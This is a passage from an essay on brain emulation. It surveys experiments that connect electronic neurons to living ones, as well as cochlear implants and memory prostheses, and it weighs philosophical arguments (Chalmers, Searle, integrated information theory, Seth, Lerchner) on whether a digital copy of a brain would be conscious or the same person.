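Researchers have already replaced a few living parts with electronics. One set of experiments used the lobster's stomatogastric system, the kind of circuit that Prinz, Bucher and Marder modelled. Its pyloric circuit has about 14 neurons, which produce a rhythm that helps to filter food. In 2000, Attila Szűcs and colleagues reported connecting an electronic neuron to living ones so that signals passed both ways. When the living neurons had lost their normal rhythm, the electronic neuron restored it, even if its own firing was irregular. But the mixed circuit's behaviour depended on the connection's strength and on whether it was positive or negative.

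Similar experiments have worked in other animals. *RTHybrid* describes software that runs on an ordinary four-core desktop computer and connects a simulated neuron to a living one from a crab's pyloric circuit. In leeches, two neurons that inhibit each other help set the rhythm of the heartbeat. *Real-time biomimetic Central Pattern Generators in an FPGA for hybrid experiments* reports that a silicon neuron paired with a living one produced oscillations "remarkably similar" to the natural ones. The paper also describes fitting 240 simulated rhythm circuits on a single reprogrammable chip.

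Mammalian neurons can also form working circuits with artificial ones. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* describes how Le Masson and colleagues connected model neurons to living ones from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. With enough inhibition, the mixed circuit stopped passing on sensory signals, as the thalamus does during sleep.

Faster computers help here because the program has to compute each step quickly enough to keep up with the living neuron. But connecting the two is often harder than the computing. Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons*, explain that living neurons and models usually have different voltages and time scales, so researchers have to adjust the signals between them. Doing this by hand is slow, and the tissue survives for only a limited time.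 The adjustment also makes the results a little less impressive, since researchers can tune the connection until the circuit behaves normally.

Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, made a closer match by fitting the artificial ion channels on their chips to recordings from living cells. They reproduced two kinds of rat neuron, one involved in breathing and one from the hippocampus. The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* reports that the underlying model predicted the responses of brainstem neurons with 94 to 97 per cent accuracy. The chips use about a billionth of the power a standard microprocessor needs, according to MIT Technology Review's *A silicon chip that mimics the brain's neurons could help fight paralysis*. But the test covered only how the cells respond to electrical input, so it leaves out nearly everything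 on Cao's list.

In 2020, Scott Keene and colleagues connected an artificial synapse to living cells that release dopamine. According to ASBMB's *Making computer chips act more like brain cells*, the dopamine changes the electrical state of the artificial half, and more dopamine changes it more. This shows that electronics can respond to a chemical signal, but the device responds to only one of the brain's many chemicals, and the signal travels only from the cells to the device.

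People already live with larger replacements, such as the cochlear implant, which does part of the job of the inner ear's hair cells by turning sound into nerve signals. A processor divides sound into frequency bands, and 12 to 22 electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve. Many users can follow a conversation in a quiet room without reading lips, though most find music and noisy places difficult. The implant replaces a sense organ, and the user's brain still does all the work of understanding speech. The brain also needs months to adapt to the unfamiliar signals, so the implant's success is partly due to the brain's ability to adapt.

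Memory prostheses come closer to replacing brain tissue. In 2011, Theodore Berger and colleagues trained rats to remember which of two levers they had just pressed. They recorded neurons in one part of the hippocampus, called CA3, and built a model that predicted the resulting activity in the next part, CA1. When they blocked synaptic transmission with a drug, the rats did worse, but stimulating CA1 with the model's patterns restored their performance. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported using a similar method in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, and the patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35 per cent. These patients still had a working hippocampus, so the device assisted it rather than replacing it.

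| Replacement | What it stood in for | What researchers measured | What stayed biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic neuron in a lobster | One neuron in a circuit of about 14 | Whether the rhythm returned | Its partner neurons |
| Fitted silicon neurons | The electrical response of two types of rat neuron | Match between predicted and recorded voltage | No living circuit in this test |
| Cochlear implant | Hair cells in the inner ear | Understanding of speech | The auditory nerve and the whole brain |
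| Memory prosthesis in rats | Some signals from CA3 to CA1 | Choice of the correct lever | Almost all of the hippocampus and the rest of the brain |

These results refute the claim that electronics can never do a neuron's job in a living circuit. They provide little evidence about whether electronics could do every neuron's job at once, because each device relied on living tissue to adapt to it or interpret its signals, and a brain with no living parts would have no such tissue. Most of the tests also lasted hours or less, which is too short to reveal slow changes in synapses. Cochlear implants last for decades, but they don't have to store memories.

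### Coarse and fine descriptions

Cochlear implants also show why "Does it do the same thing?" often has no single answer. In 1995, Robert Shannon and colleagues reduced recorded speech to a few bands of noise that rose and fell with the original sound. With only three or four bands, listeners with normal hearing could understand most simple sentences, but the noise had lost most of the voice's melody. A very coarse copy is therefore enough if hearing means understanding words in a quiet room, but not if it includes enjoying a string quartet.

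A description of the mind can be too general or too detailed to use for emulation. Many machines fit a description such as "stores information and uses it to choose actions", but so do people with completely different memories and characters. A description of every molecule in someone's brain would include everything that mattered, but perhaps only living tissue could practically satisfy it. An emulation needs a description detailed enough to predict what a particular brain would do and simple enough for a computer to run.

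For behaviour and thinking, premise 5 largely depends on premises 2 and 4. If the roadmap's participants are right that levels 4 to 6 capture what matters, any material that reproduces the causes and effects at those levels should work. Faster computers can make finer descriptions practical to run on silicon, though they can't change how much detail a brain uses. In Chirimuuta's terms, a brain that is practically medium dependent today might not be in 30 years.

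The right level also depends on whether the aim is to copy a particular person's brain or to build a new one that thinks at a human level. A new brain doesn't have to preserve anyone's memories and habits, so silicon might support human-level thinking well before it could be used to copy a person.

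## Whether a digital copy would be conscious

A silicon computer could think at a human level without feeling anything. Philosophers usually call a system conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is "something it is like" to be that system. A person with a headache is conscious in this sense, and a stone presumably is not. An emulation of a migraine patient might help researchers study the disease whether or not it was conscious, but running it could be cruel if it felt the pain.

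Unlike a copy that only has to do a person's job, a conscious copy depends on multiple realizability. Sandberg and Bostrom think that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for that thesis. But an accurate emulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because it would reproduce whatever makes the original person say so. In terms of probability:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if conscious) / P(report if not conscious)

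If the emulation would make the same report either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

An emulation's claim to be conscious might still reveal something about people. A language model can talk about feelings because it learned from human writing. But if an emulation built only from facts about neurons started to wonder about its own experience, that would show that the way neurons affect one another is enough to explain why people talk about consciousness, though not that it is enough to produce consciousness.

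### Replacing neurons one at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) presents the best-known argument that a silicon copy would be conscious. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Chalmers argues that two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same experiences. Functional organisation means how many parts a system has, which states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system would do. Chalmers thinks that for a brain, describing each neuron is probably enough.

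He starts by supposing that the principle is false, so that a silicon duplicate of him, called Robot, has no experience at all. He then imagines turning himself into Robot:

1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron would. Tiny devices convert chemical signals into digital ones and back.
2. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips now communicate directly.
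3. This continues until only chips are left. The functional organisation is the same at every stage, so Chalmers behaves normally throughout.
4. He was conscious at the start and, by supposition, isn't at the end. His experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded.

If consciousness vanished suddenly as neurons were replaced one by one, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, could end all of a person's experience. Chalmers rejects this possibility because no known fundamental law of nature has such a discontinuity.

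If experience faded, there must be someone in between, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe says the uniforms are bright red and his head is throbbing, but he experiences only a pale pink and a faint twinge. Joe is healthy and reasons as well as ever, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which case Robot is conscious too.

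This doesn't rule out that Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red. To deal with that possibility, Chalmers imagines replacing his brain a tenth at a time. If the colour he sees changes from red to blue along the way, it must change by enough to notice at one of the steps. A surgeon builds a silicon version of the tenth replaced at that step and installs it beside the original, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch repeatedly would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. But Chalmers's functional organisation would stay the same, so he would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple. He finds these "dancing qualia" even harder to believe in than fading ones.

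He also points out that the molecules in an ordinary brain are constantly changing in ways that don't affect what its neurons do. If such changes could alter experience, the colours everyone sees might be shifting all the time.

An emulation, however, is a program, not a collection of neuron-sized chips. Chalmers covers this case by imagining tiny people in place of the neurons. They gradually take over one another's work, keeping a written record of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. A processor runs an emulation in much the same way, reading each neuron's state from memory and updating it. Chalmers argues that the system would still be conscious as long as the pattern of causes and effects survived among the records.

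### Whether anyone would notice the change

Critics mainly reject the premise that a rational, attentive person could not be so wrong about their own experience. Their best reason is that the person would be checking their experience with the same brain. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks introspection could easily miss a real change in experience if the back of the brain kept sending exactly the same signals to the front. The thought experiment is designed so that whatever part of the brain does the checking receives the same signals before and after the switch.

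Chalmers relies on the fact that people are usually right about whether their experience is vivid or dull. In ordinary life, though, experience changes along with how the brain works. Someone falling asleep, for example, becomes less aware and less responsive. Nobody has a record of how well introspection works when experience changes and everything else stays the same.

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, reports Ned Block's objection that Chalmers's argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the brain's material, replacing the material would change it, and the person might not notice. Seth supports this with research on change blindness, in which people miss large changes in what they see. But people in those experiments are usually attending to something else, whereas in Chalmers's thought experiment he is looking straight at the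 apple.

John Searle accepted that experience might fade. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Searle imagines a patient who wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's panic would be a new mental state, and nothing in his brain's organisation has changed to produce it. This is a good answer to Searle, but it doesn't work against Schwitzgebel, whose patient has no new beliefs and fails to notice the fading.

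A different objection is that no chip could do everything a neuron does, for the biological reasons that Cao and Godfrey-Smith give. Chalmers replies that his principle would then not apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, explains that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar cells to have the right organisation. The objection could therefore make the principle useless for emulation without refuting it.

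Chalmers says his argument makes its conclusion plausible but does not prove it. He shows that anyone who denies that a silicon duplicate would be conscious has to accept that a healthy person could be completely wrong about their own experience. This is a real weakness in the critics' position, but they have given a reasonable explanation of how someone could be so wrong.

### Simulated brains and simulated storms

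Searle's case against conscious computers began with a thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following an English rule book for manipulating the symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man does everything the computer would do.

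One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument was that the program might simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, as an emulation would. Searle answered by imagining that the man in the room operates a system of water pipes with a valve for each synapse. He follows a rule book to decide which valves to open, and the pipes copy the pattern of the neurons' firing. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He argued that the simulation copies the formal pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause mental states, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

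Both examples depend on intuition. A common reply is that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, since no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Chalmers adds that it seems just as strange for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons to produce consciousness, and yet they do. It's also hard to have a reliable intuition about a system as slow as the man in the room. At one operation a second, he would take more than 300 million years to simulate one second of even the simple model of a human brain, which needs about 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.

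A digital copy of a brain might think without being conscious. A simulated abacus gets sums right, but simulated rain does not make anything wet, and consciousness might be like rain even if thinking is like arithmetic. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* suggests that consciousness may resemble thinking, which seems to be computational, but admits they have not seen a compelling argument for this.

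### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in 2004, gives a more specific reason why a digital copy might not be conscious. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this.

A simplified version of an early measure shows the idea. Take two switches, each on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. At every step, each switch copies the other's last position. If you know both positions now, you know both positions next, which is 2 bits of information. If you know only one switch's position now, you learn nothing about where that same switch will be next. The whole therefore has 2 bits that its parts lack:

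2 − (0 + 0) = 2

If each switch instead just keeps its own position, the whole still gives 2 bits, but each part gives 1 on its own:

2 − (1 + 1) = 0

The current version of the theory is much more complicated, but it still compares a whole system with its parts.

Suppose a computer simulates the two switches that copy each other. It stores their positions in two memory cells, and a processor reads and updates them. Unlike the switches, the cells don't act directly on each other. According to the theory, Φ depends only on what physical components do to one another, so the connection between the simulated switches doesn't affect the computer's Φ.

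*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), by Graham Findlay, Giulio Tononi and colleagues, compares small networks of on/off units with a simple computer that simulates them perfectly. Under integrated information theory, the computer doesn't have the experience that the simulated network would have, whatever the network does.

By the same reasoning, an ordinary digital computer running a perfect emulation would have little or no consciousness. A simulated neuron might affect a thousand others, but the transistors that store its voltage directly affect only a few of their neighbours. Any consciousness the computer did have would depend on the chip's circuits, not on the person it was emulating.

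This conflicts with the last step of Chalmers's argument. A chip for every neuron, wired as the neurons were, might keep the physical structure that the theory requires. Replacing the chips with one processor that works from stored records would destroy that structure.

Neuromorphic hardware might keep that structure if separate physical parts acted on one another as neurons do. Mahowald and Douglas's analogue silicon neurons come close. Many larger chips, including IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, don't, because they save space by using the same digital circuits to update many neurons in turn. Someone who accepted the theory and wanted a conscious copy would need to choose hardware for its physical layout, even if a cluster of graphics chips ran the same model faster.

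Evidence from the cerebellum gives integrated information theory some support. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people can lose it and remain conscious. According to the theory, this is because the cerebellum works as many fairly separate circuits, so it has a low Φ despite its size.

In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that, under the theory, a simple device with no intelligence could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that even a large, regular grid of logic gates could be conscious. Φ is also impossible to calculate exactly for anything like a brain. There are about 4 × 10<sup>90</sup> ways to divide just the 302 neurons of a roundworm into two groups, too many for any computer to try.

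Another criticism is that experiments couldn't confirm the theory's claims about machines. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that a network with feedback loops can be "unfolded" into one without loops that gives the same outputs over a limited time. The theory gives the unfolded network a Φ of zero, although its reports of experience would be the same. Supporters can reply that the theory should be tested on people, whose reports we already trust, and then applied to machines. In a test on 256 people, published in *Nature* in 2025, researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that the theory predicted, though some of its other predictions did better. In 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience, but that label doesn't fit well because experiments can contradict the theory's predictions.

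### Biological naturalism

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though some may not be. Much of his case is against computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness.

Seth argues that some of what brains do may not be computation. The steps of a Turing machine, for example, have an order but no particular duration, whereas the exact timing of events in the brain may matter. He also cites research suggesting that neurons fire some spikes partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of metabolism. If so, even the brain's basic signals are hard to separate from the processes that keep its cells alive.

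None of this shows that consciousness needs life, but Seth proposes that it does. His reason, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, is that the function of consciousness is to regulate a precarious body that has to keep itself in existence. An emulation could include a model of the body, with a simulated heart rate and blood sugar. But if Seth is right, this would probably not be enough for consciousness, because the computer doesn't have to regulate anything to continue existing.

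The two halves of Seth's case have different consequences for emulation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that computational functionalism is the claim that computation is sufficient for consciousness, while biological naturalism is the claim that life is necessary for it. If computation isn't sufficient, ordinary digital computers could therefore lack consciousness even if life isn't necessary.

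Several researchers have replied to Seth. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely so heavily on the theory that brains work by prediction. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If they aren't, engineers might be able to build them into a machine. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further and argues that there are very unlikely to be convincing limits on which materials can be conscious, partly because engineers can now combine living and artificial materials.

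Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, ask what experiment could support biological naturalism. They first consider the version in which a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still not be conscious. If a chip replaced part of a patient's brain and did the same job, the patient would pass every test and insist that nothing had changed, so no experiment could show that consciousness had been lost. Researchers have produced simple visual experiences in a blind patient by stimulating the brain with implanted electrodes, but they know this only because the patient told them. If this version of biological naturalism were right, they could never be sure that the report was true.

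In the other version, living tissue matters because it can process information in ways that a machine can't. This claim is testable, but supporters would have to show that one feature is both unique to biology and necessary for consciousness. Researchers have linked consciousness to the way dendrites combine signals, for example, but haven't shown that a machine couldn't combine them in the same way. Pointing to chaos in the brain isn't enough either, since climate models capture the typical behaviour of a chaotic atmosphere without following it exactly.

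Klatzmann and Doerig make a good case that biological naturalists need better evidence. But as they acknowledge, a claim can be true even if nobody can test it. Their argument also doesn't help confirm that a digital copy is conscious, because if reports can't show that the patient with the chip has lost consciousness, they can't show that the patient still has it either.

### Lerchner's argument about computation

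In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner tries to settle the question without a theory of consciousness. He argues that a computer can simulate consciousness but can't make it actually occur. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that the findings don't represent the company's views.

The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and Lerchner argues that they count as 1s and 0s only because someone treats a range of voltages as the same symbol. The same sequence of voltages could represent a melody, the melody played backwards, or a series of stock prices, and nothing in the chip determines which. Lerchner concludes that computation requires a conscious "mapmaker" to assign the symbols, so consciousness must come before computation and can't be a product of it.

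On this view, an emulation is like a computer model of photosynthesis, which can track every reaction without making any glucose. Lerchner answers Chalmers in the same way, arguing that a chip that copies only a neuron's firing leaves out its metabolism, so replacing the neurons with such chips would remove the physical basis of experience. But Lerchner thinks a nonliving, synthetic system might be conscious if it had the right physical processes.

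*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies that Lerchner's argument needs a further premise to get from the choice of labels to the claim that computation presupposes consciousness. The labels seem less important for an emulation than Lerchner suggests, for the reason Chalmers gave in reply to Putnam's argument about a rock. Calling a stored voltage a stock price doesn't change what happens when someone alters the voltage, and Chalmers's principle is about those causes and effects.

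A transistor in the circuit responds to 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts in nearly the same way, without anyone deciding that it should. Lerchner would object that a mapmaker still has to decide that the two voltages are the same symbol. Lerchner accepts that circuits settle into stable states but denies that stability makes those states symbols. Lerchner may be right about this, but if consciousness depends on a pattern of causes and effects, the states don't have to be symbols.

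Lerchner also points out that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because of pain. But many of a neuron's ion channels also open because of a voltage, and neurons somehow help to produce pain. To explain why a neuron's physics can do this while the physics of a chip running an emulation can't, Lerchner needs to know which physical processes consciousness requires. Knowing that requires at least part of the theory of consciousness that the argument was supposed to do without.

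Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, is more sympathetic to Lerchner. Bishop agrees that computation alone isn't enough for consciousness, and traces Lerchner's main claims to earlier critics of computational theories, including Searle. Bishop thinks consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism, though this leaves artificial consciousness possible.

### If the right computations are enough

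In a 2023 report on consciousness in AI, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis and used theories of consciousness to identify signs of it that a computer could have. One was global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to systems such as memory, speech and planning. They judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one that was.

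If their hypothesis is true, a good emulation should be an excellent candidate for consciousness. It would have a global workspace if the original brain had one, so nobody would have to design one. The emulation would need enough detail to reproduce the relevant computations, which might be less than it would need to preserve every memory.

As Seth notes, Butlin, Long and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the computational hypothesis. Anaesthetics, sleep and brain injuries provide some evidence for it, because they change consciousness while changing how the brain processes information. But they also change the brain's biology. Researchers have never been able to study a person's information processing apart from living tissue, so this evidence can't distinguish the computational hypothesis from its rivals.

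Faster hardware doesn't help with any of these arguments. If the right computations are enough, an emulation running 720 times slower than a brain would still be conscious, but an hour of its experience would take a month. If consciousness needs metabolism or a particular physical structure, running the same machine faster wouldn't supply either. Speed is relevant only to a minor gap in Chalmers's argument. The surgeon can't swap a circuit for one that runs much faster or slower, so the argument doesn't strictly rule out that a change of speed alone would change experience, though Chalmers sees little reason to think it would.

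### Whether the copy is the same person

A conscious copy might still not be the person whose brain was scanned. Suppose two copies of the same scan run in separate rooms. They start with the same memories but soon have different experiences, so they are two people, and they can't both be the one original person. Some philosophers conclude that neither is. Others, following Derek Parfit, think that what matters in survival is the continuation of someone's memories and character, even if the copy isn't strictly the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion is whether it would be rational for the original person to care about the copy's future as their own. Asking the copy wouldn't settle the matter, because it would remember being the original whether or not it was the same person.
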